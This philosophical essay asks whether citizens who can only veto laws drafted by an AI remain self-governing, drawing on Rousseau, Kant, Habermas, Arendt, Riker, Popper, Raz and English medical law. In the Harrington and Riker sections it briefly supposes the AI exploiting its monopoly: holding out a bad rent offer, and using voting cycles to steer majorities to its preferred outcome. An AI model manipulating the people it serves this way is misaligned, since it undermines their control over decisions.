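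This is good support for the veto-only arrangement, since Rousseau apparently saw no conflict between making a law and merely approving it. But the citizens of his ideal republic elect their magistrates every year, while the assembly's citizens have no say in who drafts their laws. Writers also often use dedications to pay compliments, and Rousseau may have described Geneva as he wished it were.

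Scholars disagree about Rousseau's considered view. Putterman (2005), in *Rousseau on the People as Legislative Gatekeepers, Not Framers*, argues that Rousseau's people have only a right to participate while others set the agenda. Scott (2005), in *Rousseau's Anti–Agenda-Setting Agenda and Contemporary Democratic Theory*, denies that the people hand over the power to initiate laws. He objects that Putterman's solution to the problem of self-legislation is what Rousseau saw as the greatest danger to self-legislation. The *Social Contract* does not settle the matter. In it, Rousseau remarks that governments always take care to let only their own members make proposals, then says that the subject would need a book to itself.

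He returned to the subject in his *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764). According to *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* (2022), he thought the government should be able to reject citizens' requests to change the law, because a democratic constitution could not last if any one citizen could start the legislative process. According to the article, this worry is more practical than principled. If so, a good way of screening proposals could address it.

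In 1793, the Marquis de Condorcet drafted a French constitution that would have let citizens propose new laws or changes to old ones. A citizen would need 50 signatures to make his local assembly consider a proposal. With enough support, it would move up through the district and the region to the national legislature. If the legislature refused to take it up, every local assembly would consider the question. If the assemblies disagreed with the legislature, the voters would replace it.

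The assembly example fails Rousseau's test on both Putterman's and Scott's readings. Only 100 people can reject a draft, and Rousseau held that nobody can represent the sovereign people. He later allowed delegates in large states such as Poland, but they would serve short terms and follow their voters' instructions exactly. He also required the assembled people to vote regularly on whether to keep their form of government and whether to keep the people running it. If all citizens could vote on each draft and vote regularly on whether to keep the AI, Putterman's Rousseau could accept the laws as their own. Scott's Rousseau would still object that they could not propose any.

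### Sovereigns who sleep

Rousseau explains how a people that proposes nothing can still be sovereign by distinguishing the sovereign, which makes the laws, from the government, which carries them out. In *Of the Social Contract, Part 2*, he compares a free action to a walk. A person has to want to go somewhere, and her feet have to carry her there. In a state, the people supply the will and the government supplies the feet. The comparison leaves open who suggests the destination, since a walker can freely decide to go where a friend proposes.

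Tuck, in *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016), holds that Rousseau considered the distinction between sovereignty and government essential if democracy was to return to a world of large commercial states. Grewal and Purdy (2018), in *The Original Theory of Constitutionalism*, explain why democracy had seemed gone for good. Early modern Europeans believed that ancient democracy had required citizens to make and administer laws constantly, which busy people scattered across a kingdom could not do. Tuck argues that separating sovereignty from government solved this problem by letting a whole people vote on its fundamental law and leave everything else to officials. His title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who pointed out that a king remains sovereign while he sleeps, and his ministers carry out the orders he gave while awake.

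Massachusetts put something like this into practice. The New Rambler's *The People Reconsidered*, a review of Tuck's book, describes the state's 1778 referendum on a proposed constitution. Voters rejected the proposal, and a convention drafted another. This time, according to *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty*, each town voted on each clause separately and could consider amendments. The towns voted on such different things that nobody could tell whether each clause had the two-thirds support it needed.

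A single yes-or-no question avoids this confusion, but it gives power to whoever words it. In the first modern plebiscite, Napoleon Bonaparte disliked the question his Council of State recommended, so he revised it.

Tuck's account could allow an AI to do nearly all the work of legislation. If the people had adopted a constitution that told the AI to draft housing, tax and traffic laws for particular purposes, the AI would resemble a minister following a sleeping king's orders. In the assembly example, however, the AI also has the sole right to propose constitutional changes, so the people can amend their constitution only when the AI gives them a draft. The political theorist Robin Douglass argues that a people who assemble only when the government calls them "are not really sovereign at all".

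Grewal and Purdy make a related complaint about the United States, whose constitution they think is now so hard to amend that the people can barely act as sovereign. This leaves officials to decide what an increasingly remote text means. The assembly's members vote often, but mostly on matters that Tuck's sovereign would leave to its ministers, and the members cannot take up the rule that gives the AI its monopoly.

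### Laws a people could have agreed to

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) and an essay on theory and practice (1793), Immanuel Kant proposed testing a law by asking whether a people could have imposed it on itself. For example, landowners could all agree to a war tax that treated them equally, even if many thought the war unnecessary, but not to one that taxed some of them and spared others in the same position. Kant held that a law that passes this test is just without an actual vote, even if the people would probably refuse it when asked.

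In Kant's time, the lawmaker who applied this test was usually a king. An AI might apply it better, because it could check how a draft would treat thousands of different groups. If justice requires only possible consent, the AI's laws could pass without an assembly, and a power to refuse would not make them more just. That power could even do harm, since the assembly might block a just law. Kant's test therefore supports handing decisions over to AI more than it supports keeping a human veto.

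The test does not determine which just law to choose, however. The old rent cap, its abolition and the mixed rule that most of the assembly wants may all pass, and someone still has to pick one. Letting the AI pick would need a separate justification, such as evidence that it makes better choices.

Kant also had grounds for rejecting the arrangement as a whole. He asked whether a church could bind its members forever to a fixed set of doctrines. He concluded that no people could impose such a rule on itself, because one generation may not prevent the next from correcting mistakes. He allowed a temporary arrangement while people waited for a better one. By the same reasoning, a people could agree to a renewable ten-year arrangement with the AI but not to a permanent monopoly.

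The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* says that Kant let the state determine particular laws in the people's name but wanted a robust public sphere that could criticise the state. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he went further and wrote that legislative authority can belong only to the united will of the people. Readers who emphasise that passage see Kant as much closer to Rousseau.

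### Discussion that can change a law

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought a lawmaker could not work out, by reflecting alone, what people would agree to. In chapter 3 of *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argued that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a process of discussion that the law itself protects. He thought the people who must obey a law should be able to see themselves as its authors. This requires both private liberties, such as freedom of movement, and equal opportunities to take part in forming the opinions and decisions that produce laws. Habermas held that neither set of rights comes first, because citizens need private liberties to take part freely and need to take part to decide what those liberties should cover.

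Later in the book, he used laws meant to help women to show the danger of leaving people out of lawmaking. Special protections for pregnant workers and mothers could make employers less willing to hire them. He concluded that nobody could work out what equal treatment required until the women affected had said in public which differences mattered to them. An AI that accurately predicted their present opinions could still miss the conclusions they would reach together, because people often find out what they think by arguing with others.

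Habermas does not require citizens to draft laws themselves. In a large democracy, officials and specialists do most of the drafting, and he expected the wider public mainly to notice problems and press the legislature to act on them. He observed that scientists, campaigners and social movements, rather than governments and large organisations, had first raised most of the great issues of recent decades, such as the risks of nuclear energy and the demands of feminism.

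The assembly's country could have excellent newspapers and lively public meetings and still fail his test. Suppose renters spend a year showing that the old law leaves lodgers unprotected. They can persuade the assembly to reject a bad housing draft, but nothing obliges the AI to write a good one. If the AI had to take up problems that the public raised, explain its choices and revise its drafts in reply to objections, the citizens might reasonably see the results as their own. Someone other than the AI would have to judge whether it had done so, because otherwise the citizens would again be relying on its goodwill.

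### Deferring to people who know more

Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) develops this argument against proposals to let better-informed people decide. She objects to blind deference, in which citizens commit to obeying whatever others decide, with no control over the decision. Ordinary trust need not be blind, since a patient who follows her doctor's advice can still ask for reasons, get a second opinion or change doctors. Lafont thinks citizens who must obey whatever the experts decide no longer govern themselves, even if the experts decide well.

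Some of the proposals she criticises would leave decisions to a minipublic, a small group of citizens chosen by lottery to study and discuss an issue. Supporters often point out that such a group resembles the population. Lafont replies that the group resembles the population less as its members learn about the issue, as they are meant to. Suppose a lottery had picked the assembly's 100 members, and 70 of them came to support a nuclear waste site after a month of study, while 70% of the country still opposed it. The other citizens would have to obey a decision that most of them reject, made for reasons they have never considered.

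Members of the assembly defer blindly if they accept a draft because they cannot follow the AI's reasoning and assume it must be right, but not if they read the draft, understand the case for it and let it pass. A veto does not prevent blind deference, and everyone outside the assembly has to defer in any case. Lafont's criticism therefore applies to the arrangement even when members conscientiously use their power to refuse.

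Lafont also argues that shortcuts may not lead to better results. Many laws work only if people cooperate, so a government that improves its policies without changing citizens' minds may achieve little. A recycling law, for example, will fail if households throw everything into the same bin. This argument depends on the technology available. If machines could sort all the waste, the AI would no longer need households to cooperate, and Lafont would have to rely on her principled objection.

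People who favour expert rule can fairly ask why a better law should wait for millions of people to understand it, especially when lives depend on it. Lafont does not require everyone to study everything. She defends constitutional courts partly because a lawsuit lets even a small minority demand reasons for a law and start a public debate about it. On her account, citizens need a way to make others reconsider a law even after it has passed, but the assembly's power ends after 30 days.

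### Beginning something new

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt was less interested in who authorises a law than in freedom, which she described as the capacity to begin something that nobody could have predicted. She called this capacity natality, because every birth brings a newcomer into the world. A Greek verb for acting, *archein*, meant both to begin and to lead. One person would start an undertaking, and others would join in and carry it through. Arendt thought Plato had separated starting an undertaking from carrying it through, so that the person who knew what to do gave orders and everyone else executed them.

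In the assembly example, the AI begins every undertaking. The citizens cannot propose one of their own to each other and make it law. In *On Revolution* (1963), Arendt made a similar complaint about the American Constitution, arguing that it gave power to the people but gave only their representatives a place to exercise it. She admired both Thomas Jefferson's plan to divide the country into small wards where everyone could take part in public business and the councils that people set up for themselves in the Hungarian uprising of 1956.

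Arendt sets a higher standard than Habermas or Lafont, because an AI could answer every objection and satisfy everyone's considered wishes and still leave citizens nothing to start. But her standard does not rule out having an outsider draft the laws. She noted that the Greeks treated a lawgiver as a craftsman, like the builder of the city wall, who could come from abroad and had to finish before politics could begin. An AI that wrote a constitution and then stopped could fill the same role.

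Citizens might also begin something by refusing. If members organised the kind of campaign described earlier, rejecting every draft until they got the law they wanted, they would be acting together in a way that nobody had planned for them. This is perhaps the best reply a defender of refusal can make to Arendt. But the campaign would be a beginning because the members organised it, and they would still have to wait for the AI to write the law.

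A serious drawback of Arendt's view is that only people who chose to take part in public affairs would have a say in them. She accepted this, and thought the rest would have excluded themselves. But a night nurse with three children might miss a ward meeting because she has no time, not because she chose to stay out. Habermas and Lafont, who want everyone to have an equal chance to influence the law, have good reason to object. Others may doubt that people need politics to begin things, since they could found a choir or a business. Arendt would answer that such projects leave someone else to shape the shared world of laws and institutions.

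### Changing the arrangement

We can see what each theory requires by adding to the citizens' powers one step at a time. Each arrangement in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Arrangement | Rousseau | Kant | Habermas | Lafont | Arendt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assembly example | Fails | Single laws can pass, but a permanent monopoly fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| All citizens vote on each draft and vote regularly on whether to keep the AI | Passes for Putterman, fails for Scott | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
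| The AI must take up problems citizens raise, give reasons they can follow, and revise its drafts and existing laws in reply | Passes for Putterman, fails for Scott | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Citizens can start a law of their own and put it to a vote | Passes, if something screens out rash proposals | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Of the five, only Rousseau, on Putterman's reading, requires the people to approve each law but requires no powers beyond refusal and dismissal. Habermas and Lafont require citizens to influence a law's purpose and content, which is already part of the power to author. The last change satisfies even Arendt, and it still lets citizens use the AI. A group of renters could decide that lodgers need protection, agree on what the law should achieve, and ask the AI to write the clauses.

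## Theories of democracy that ask only for rejection or dismissal

Arendt wanted citizens to begin things together in politics, but in every existing democracy very few people initiate laws. Some theorists conclude that she, Rousseau and Habermas asked for something that large states can't deliver. These theorists think popular control has always consisted mainly of rejecting a proposal or voting out a government. If they are right, the 100 citizens in the assembly example may have lost much less than it seems.

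### Two girls and a cake

James Harrington, whose two-chamber scheme Pettit includes in his history of republican ideas, gave an early version of this view in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He imagines two girls who have to share a cake. One divides it and the other chooses a piece. Since the chooser will take the larger piece, the divider does best by cutting it equally. Harrington thought this contained "the whole mystery of a commonwealth".

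Harrington applied the idea to twenty men who form a state. About six turn out to be wiser than the rest, and the other fourteen come to rely on their advice. The six become a senate that debates and proposes laws, and the fourteen decide whether each proposal becomes law. If the six made that decision too, they would be like a girl who cuts the cake and also picks first, because Harrington expected them to look after their own interests despite their wisdom.

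He thought a wiser proposer needed no less checking. In his reading of the Bible, the people of Israel could have rejected laws "proposed even by God himself". But he wanted the people only to decide, and he credited Sparta's long life to an assembly that voted without debating. He blamed the ruin of Athens on an assembly that debated too often. A defender of the veto-only arrangement can likewise argue that the AI should supply the wisdom while the citizens protect their interests.

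But the girls' rule works because the chooser has two pieces to pick from. Suppose the divider instead cuts one slice and says that if the other girl refuses it, neither of them will get any cake. A hungry girl may accept a tenth of the cake rather than get none. The AI that drafted a rent law at 8 for a human who wanted 5 was using the same advantage.

Letting the assembly choose between two drafts would not necessarily help. The girls' pieces come from a single cake, so making one smaller makes the other larger. Two drafts of a housing law are not linked in this way, and the AI could write both to suit itself. The girl who divides the cake also has a reason to divide it fairly, because she gets the piece the other girl leaves. Harrington's elected senators would have had a similar reason, since they would have had to live under their own laws, but an AI that gains or loses nothing under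 the laws it writes would not.

### Riker's popular veto

The American political scientist William Riker reached a negative view of democracy by asking whether votes can show what a people wants. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he concluded that they can't. Suppose the assembly could choose how to spend a budget surplus, and its members ranked the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
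|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Hospital | Railway | Tax cut |
| 33 | Railway | Tax cut | Hospital |
| 33 | Tax cut | Hospital | Railway |

The hospital beats the railway by 67 votes to 33, the railway beats the tax cut by the same margin, and the tax cut beats the hospital by 66 to 34. Each member ranks the options consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the assembly picks, about two-thirds of its members would have preferred one of the others.

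A voting method can avoid the circle, for example by giving points for first and second choices. *Can Populism Be Defended?* says Riker thought any such method gives an "arbitrary" result, one that cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences. Different methods can pick different winners from the same rankings, and there is no obvious way to tell which is best. Riker believed this was generally true of politics. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he argued that neither elections nor referendums can reveal a will of the people, if one exists at all.

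There may be no popular will to write into law, which is a serious challenge to anyone who wants the people to author their laws. Riker thought voters could still reject officials they disapproved of. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2021) quotes in *Quotation of the Day*, John Mueller endorses Riker's view that liberal democracy offers "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto" instead of popular rule. Such a veto could at least prevent tyranny and make officials responsive.

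However, cycles also weaken a veto over proposals. If the surplus is going to the hospital, the AI can propose a tax cut instead, which will pass by 66 to 34. It can then propose replacing the tax cut with the railway, and later the railway with the hospital, and each change will pass by 67 to 33. If members vote on each draft without looking ahead, the AI can stop at whichever option it prefers, even though a majority approved every step.

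A veto works better against a proposal that nearly everyone dislikes. Suppose the AI drafts a law giving the surplus to its developers, and all 100 members rank this below the other three options. They will reject the draft whichever of those three is in force. People can therefore agree on what to reject even when no alternative has a stable majority. This is probably the best way to defend a popular veto while accepting Riker's doubts about a popular will.

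The political theorist Gerry Mackie (2009), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, argues that Riker's veto amounts to removing officials at random, and that Riker can justify it only by appealing to the popular will or public good he rejects. A lottery that dismissed half of all ministers would stop most of them from ruling for life, but it would not make them responsive, because good ministers would lose their jobs as often as bad ones. Officials have a reason to respond only if voters tend to dismiss them for doing things that voters dislike, and in that case votes do reveal something about what people want.

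Critics also doubt that cycles are common. Ingham (2013) describes this as the main reply to Riker, which Mackie develops in most detail. Ingham says others argue that discussion can prevent cycles or stop them from lasting. Econlib asks which major issues the problem affects, and whether the minimum wage could really be unpopular when it seems popular. If a stable majority wants something, as with the mixed rent rule, Riker's argument gives no reason to deny it the power to propose it.

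### Dismissing a government

Karl Popper also rejected the idea that democracy is rule by the people, but he did not rely on voting paradoxes. In an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) complained that political theorists since Plato had asked who should rule, when they should have asked how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. For Popper, the simplest answer is to let a majority vote dismiss the government. He did not claim that majorities are usually right, and he pointed out that governments, not peoples, rule everywhere. He quoted Pericles, who said that only a few may originate a policy but "we are all able to judge it".

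Popper's theory supports the assembly less than it appears to, because his citizens judge the people who make policy. In an article for Der Spiegel (1987), he wrote that there are only two forms of state, those where people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those where they can't. If the AI counts as the government, the assembly belongs in the second group, because its members could reject every draft for 50 years and the AI would still write the next one. Riker's veto is also a power to remove officials, so neither theory, as it stands, supports an arrangement in which people can only reject proposals.

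The difference between rejecting a proposal and dismissing the proposer matters when the proposer keeps trying. Suppose the assembly has a 10% chance of mistakenly accepting each bad draft. An AI that submits 20 bad drafts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the citizens could dismiss it after three rejections, that chance would fall to 27%.

Popper's voters also have better evidence than the assembly. They have felt the effects of a government's policies, which Popper thought qualified them at least somewhat to judge it. The assembly has to judge each law before it takes effect and can't reconsider once its effects are known.

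Dismissal can also lead to better proposals. Popper favoured a two-party system partly because a party that lost two or three elections in a row might search frantically for new ideas. He opposed even benevolent dictatorship, writing that it would rob everyone else of their responsibility. He thought no majority, however large, should be entitled to give up the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government. On that view, citizens could not rightly vote for an AI that nobody could remove.

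In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter gave voters a similar role. He defined democracy as a method of reaching political decisions in which individuals compete for votes to win the power to decide. Voters choose who will settle the issues, and normally control those people only by refusing to re-elect them.

This asks little of citizens, but it rules out a case close to the assembly example. Schumpeter described a constitutional monarchy in which voters and parliament have all the rights they would have in a country like Britain, except that the king chooses the ministers. The king may be popular enough to beat any rival, and the voters may reject every proposal to change the system. Schumpeter still denied that the system was democratic, because nobody had a way to compete for the power to govern. Most citizens might likewise choose the AI as drafter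 if they had a choice, but nobody can run against it.

Competition matters in this theory because it brings neglected wishes into politics. Schumpeter observed that a group such as the unemployed may want something for decades without effect, until a politician organises them and adds their demand to his programme. In the assembly example, if the AI ignores the workers whose employers can fire them for their political views, it has no rival who could win power by taking up their cause.

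### Coalitions that agree only on what to stop

Rosanvallon, a French historian of democracy, describes a politics in which refusal plays a much larger part. In *Counter-Democracy* (2008), he argues that citizens increasingly act as watchdogs, veto-holders and judges between elections. "The power of the people is a veto power," he writes. People who could not make governments act learned to stop them instead. He thinks this is partly because it is easier to recognise success in stopping a government. If protesters force it to withdraw a bill, everyone can see that they have won, whereas people who campaign for fairer taxes may argue for years about whether they have got them.

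Opponents of a measure also don't need to agree with each other to stop it, which makes a veto easy to use. For the same reason, a veto is a poor way to tell the AI what to write. Suppose 60 members of the assembly reject a rent law, 30 because it is too hard on landlords and 30 because it is too easy on them. If the AI sees only the vote, it can't tell what was wrong with the draft, and a change that satisfies one half will annoy the other.

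Rosanvallon called these powers a buttress for elected government and did not want them to replace elections. He worried that rejection was taking over elections as well, and noted that French voters had voted out every government since 1981 regardless of its policies. He contrasted the rebels and dissidents of the past with people who refuse without picturing a different future. Members of the assembly could easily become like the second group, because they have little reason to work out a programme they can never propose.

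He also discusses tacit elections, in which a sole candidate takes office without a vote. Britain introduced this procedure in 1872, and critics elsewhere attacked it as "spineless democracy". Yet a single rival could have forced a vote by standing. No citizen could have put forward a rival to a draft that passes after 30 days of silence, though the two procedures may look similar.

### What most citizens would lose

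These theories suggest an objection to anyone alarmed by the veto-only arrangement, which is that most citizens write no laws now. Suppose a country with 50 million adults elects a parliament of 500 every five years. Even if nobody served twice, only 5,000 people would serve over 50 years, or at most one adult in 10,000. If an AI took over the drafting, nearly everyone else would lose a power they had never used. If all adults could also vote on each draft, they would gain a direct say over individual laws.

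Existing democracies are also hard to defend as a standard. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) considers governments whose officials win regular elections and then have wide discretion until the next one. It accepts that equality gives people reasons to prefer these governments to oligarchies or hereditary monarchies, but argues that their distinctive features are themselves problematic from the standpoint of equality.

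The natural reply is that today's lawmakers are fellow citizens, that voters can replace them, and that anyone may stand for office. Popper and Schumpeter give good reasons to care whether voters can replace their lawmakers. A citizen who has never drafted a law can still help choose who drafts them, and lawmakers who want to keep their jobs have to take her into account.

The right to run for office is of limited use to most people. Schumpeter remarked that everyone is free to compete for political leadership in the same sense that everyone is free to start another textile mill. But people who will never run can benefit when others do. If the law doesn't protect lodgers, for example, one of them can run for parliament and the rest can vote for her. Lodgers don't have this option when only an AI may draft laws.

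Whether it matters that lawmakers are fellow citizens depends on what makes democracy valuable. The philosopher Niko Kolodny gives an answer that doesn't rely on authorship. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that democracy is justified by giving people what they want or by realising a kind of self-government. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) appeals instead to claims against inferiority, which are claims that no one should stand above or below anyone else. In a review of the book, Sharp (2023) stresses that these claims differ from claims to be better off or not to be dominated.

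On this view, letting one family write every law would be wrong even if the laws were good and a court prevented any abuse, because everyone else would rank below that family. Equal votes and the power to dismiss lawmakers make it easier to see lawmakers as equals who hold office temporarily.

It is less clear that an AI would make anyone inferior. A farmer depends on the weather without ranking below it. If the AI has no social standing and no person controls it, the citizens might all be equally powerless, with none of them above another. Kolodny's account could even favour this arrangement over a parliament, where some people have more power than others. In *Replies*, Kolodny suggests two possible remedies for inequalities that arise from a society's material and symbolic frameworks. One is to give people equal influence over those frameworks. The other is to change them so that they give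 nobody greater power, authority or unmerited regard than others. Taking lawmaking away from every human might achieve the second remedy, though it would be a strange way to do so.

The assembly example doesn't achieve even this kind of equality, because its 100 members have a veto that everyone else lacks. Letting every adult vote on each draft would fix that. But a greater inequality would remain if the AI's developers decided what its laws should aim for, because they would have far more power than anyone who could only refuse the results. Giving citizens equal influence over those aims would remove that inequality, but it would also give them part of the power to author the laws.

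Some philosophers doubt that political power and social rank are so closely linked. *Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that unequal power is at best contingently related to social inequality. If so, people could live as social equals even if developers, or a hundred veto-holders, had more political power than the rest, and a critic of the arrangement would need some other objection to that power. Even Kolodny's account might give the critic little to object to if nobody controlled the AI and every adult had the same veto. She would then have to argue for self-government on grounds other than equality.

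## Personal autonomy: refusing an offer and directing a life

A critic who can't fault the veto-only arrangement on grounds of equality can appeal instead to the value of running one's own life. That value is easier to examine with one person, such as the woman whose AI planner proposes one job, one flat and one suitor at a time. She can refuse each proposal, but she can't look for alternatives herself or tell the planner what to look for. Suppose the planner never lies to her and nobody punishes her for refusing. Whether she directs her own life then depends on what personal autonomy requires.

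### Part author of a life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra 2016) explains that Raz used "autonomy" both for a life that someone has actually shaped and for the capacity to shape one. Raz thought the capacity was valuable only because using it is valuable. He thought it required the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

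Raz imagined two people whose options are inadequate. A man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life, with enough food to keep him alive without suffering. He can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her decisions matter enormously, but they are all about staying alive. Raz thought neither person is autonomous, because autonomy requires both trivial choices and choices with lasting consequences, such as whom to befriend and what work to do, and people can't be autonomous if they must devote every choice to survival.

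The man in the pit has a very strong power to refuse, since nobody can make him eat or sleep. He also has independence in Raz's sense, because nobody coerces or manipulates him, but his options are very poor.

The planner could leave the woman in a more comfortable version of the pit. Suppose it offers her 30 jobs over five years, all in insurance offices in her home town, and she refuses 29 of them. She has used her veto often, but she has never had the chance to become a carpenter or move abroad. Under Raz's test, which Wall quotes in *Autonomy and Options*, a person's options must let her exercise, over her life, all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to exercise, including moving around and using the imagination and affections. She must also be able to decline to develop any of them. A planner that offered very different kinds of work might pass this test, so Raz's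 theory doesn't rule out a veto-only arrangement, but it makes the woman's autonomy depend on what the planner offers.

Wall thinks the test may be too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish, a religious community that limits its use of modern technology, let members move around, use their imaginations and occupy their minds, but Wall doesn't think those members have an adequate range of options. He adds that options suited to most people may not suit a particular person. A planner could offer a thousand varied careers and still leave out the only one a gifted violinist wants.

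A right to refuse also doesn't guarantee independence. It protects the woman if the planner tries to move her to a flat against her will, but the planner could still manipulate her by showing her five dismal flats first, so that a mediocre one looks good. Burra points out that, for Raz, manipulation can invade someone's autonomy without removing any of her options. A threat can also make the consequences of refusing too severe for someone to use the right. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the pianist can refuse and perhaps find a satisfactory life without the piano. Raz thought the pianist's options were still inadequate, because he could continue the life he had only by obeying.

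Raz denied that a right against coercion was enough for autonomy. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes Raz's remark that "no short list of concrete rights is sufficient", because autonomy also depends on goods that people provide collectively. For example, a person can design buildings alone, but she can't be an architect unless her society has such a profession. If planners stopped proposing architecture to anyone, the profession would eventually disappear, even if everyone kept the right to refuse other work.

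On Wall's view, the woman could be happy with what she gets and still lack control over her life. He describes someone who has almost no significant options but is lucky enough to lead the life she wants. She gets this life because she would have chosen it if she could, but Wall thinks she lacks control because she can't shape her life herself. He also imagines a person who deliberates carefully over several options and picks the best, then learns that it was the only one really open to him. He got what he wanted, but he may reasonably feel that his decision lacked something. The woman would be in his position if the planner showed her three flats and she chose one, then learned that the other two already had tenants.

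Raz's theory gives the planner a better defence in another respect. He thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something good, so a planner that withheld only bad jobs and cruel suitors would take nothing of value from the woman. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects this condition as too strong, and Wall argues that some people need access to options that are immoral in some respects. Even if Raz is right, somebody has to decide which options are bad, and the woman can't correct the planner if it wrongly counts motorcycling or the priesthood among them.

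A power to refuse is worth most to people who have already chosen how to live. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around a family farm and must be able to keep farming to live on his own terms. If a planner proposes that he sell up and retrain, the power to refuse protects what matters most to him. It does much less for an 18-year-old who hasn't yet chosen anything, since refusing an offer may just leave her living with her parents. It also won't protect the farmer against falling milk prices, which can put him out of business without his consent.

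### Endorsing someone else's plan

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin paid less attention to a person's options and more to her attitude towards her own motives. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act. The other is glad to have it and would try to revive it if it faded. Both take the drug, but Frankfurt held that only the willing addict takes it of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. Frankfurt later wrote that how someone came to identify with a desire makes no difference to whether he acts freely.

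Dworkin applied a similar idea to autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described it as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. On this view, a woman who takes up nursing because the planner suggested it could be fully autonomous if she reflects on her reasons for wanting to be a nurse and accepts them. Most people get their ideas from parents, friends, teachers and books. If this made their lives less their own, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

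If endorsement is what matters, it is not clear why the woman needs a veto, though the appeal to endorsement seems to be the strongest support a defender of refusal could hope for. Frankfurt had argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible for what he does even if he couldn't have done otherwise. In his example, a man decides for his own reasons to do something, while a second man is ready to force him if he wavers but never needs to. Suppose the planner would have made the woman a nurse whatever she said, and she was delighted with the idea. On Frankfurt's view, she becomes a nurse just as freely as if she could have refused. His argument therefore supports handing the decision to the planner as much as it supports letting her refuse.

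A defender of the veto can use Frankfurt's distinctions to reply. Frankfurt thought the willing addict acted of his own free will but didn't have a free will, because the craving would have moved him whether or not he endorsed it. The defender can say that the happy nurse is like the addict. She does what she wants, but her wishes would affect what happens only if she had a right to refuse.

Wall objects that endorsement isn't enough even when a person reflects well. He imagines someone who has every psychological capacity that such theories require, but whose use of those capacities is controlled by a manipulator. The person endorses his motives but is still subject to another's will. Dworkin had tried to handle such cases by requiring that manipulation and deception not shape the person's reflection. That condition brings Dworkin's view closer to Raz's, because it takes into account how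 a person came to accept a plan.

It also matters whether she can change her mind. Suppose the woman agrees at 20, after careful thought, to follow the planner for life. Wall distinguishes a life that someone autonomously chose from a life in which she goes on making decisions. He thinks autonomy contributes to a person's well-being only if she continues to exercise it. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill believed that women entered Mormon polygamous marriages freely, but he described those marriages as chains. Wall doesn't object to every binding commitment, since a marriage between equals also closes off some options but leaves both partners with plenty. The planner would close off far more, because it would make every later proposal about her work, home and relationships.

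Frankfurt and Dworkin are right that a plan can be one's own even if somebody else thought of it. An aunt who suggests nursing to her niece doesn't take control of the niece's life. But the niece can also ask other relatives, visit a hospital or train as a plumber, whereas the woman with the planner, if she refuses a plan, can only wait for the next one.

### Patients who may refuse but not demand

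Medicine has long distinguished refusing a treatment from choosing one. The BMA, the British doctors' association, says autonomy perhaps has the most force when patients refuse life-sustaining treatment. Patients don't have a corresponding right to whatever treatment they want. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005) is a leading English authority on the difference.

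Leslie Burke was 45 and had a degenerative brain condition that would eventually leave him unable to swallow. He expected to stay mentally competent until close to death and feared that doctors would stop tube-feeding him because they judged his life not worth living. He challenged the General Medical Council's guidance to doctors. A High Court judge largely agreed with him, ruling that his decision to receive tube feeding would settle whether it was in his best interests. The Council appealed.

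The Court of Appeal held that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal even when treatment would clearly help. A patient may, for example, refuse a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. But the court said the right of self-determination does not entitle patients to insist on a particular treatment. Doctors decide which treatments would benefit a patient and explain them, and the patient accepts one or refuses them all. If the patient asks for a different treatment that the doctor thinks is unsuitable, the doctor need not provide it but should offer to arrange a second opinion.

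The judges also explained why patients seem to have more choice than this. When a doctor offers three suitable treatments, a patient who refuses two of them in effect picks the third. The court said this apparent right to choose only reflects the doctor's duty to provide a treatment that is good for the patient and acceptable to him. The woman with the planner would have a similar choice if the planner showed her three jobs at a time.

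The court allowed the Council's appeal, but the Judicial Communications Office's *Judgment Summary* (2005) stressed that this did not mean Burke had lost. The judges said that doctors who deliberately ended his life by stopping feeding against his wishes would have no defence to a murder charge. Burke would therefore get what he wanted, but the duty to feed him came from doctors' general duty to care for patients, and his wish merely underlined it. A patient could not require doctors to continue tube feeding in the last stage of an illness, when it might no longer prolong life and could even hasten death.

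English law makes the same distinction when patients decide in advance. The court noted that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors to follow a valid advance refusal of treatment, but only to consider an advance request for treatment when judging the patient's best interests.

A case that the Disability Rights Commission brought to the court shows why a right to refuse may not be enough. Jane Campbell, who had a severe muscle-wasting condition, caught pneumonia in 2003. Two consultants were inclined to think she would not want artificial respiration if she needed it to survive. They changed their minds only after her husband showed them a photograph of her receiving her degree. A right to refuse treatment could not help her, because the danger was that nobody would offer it.

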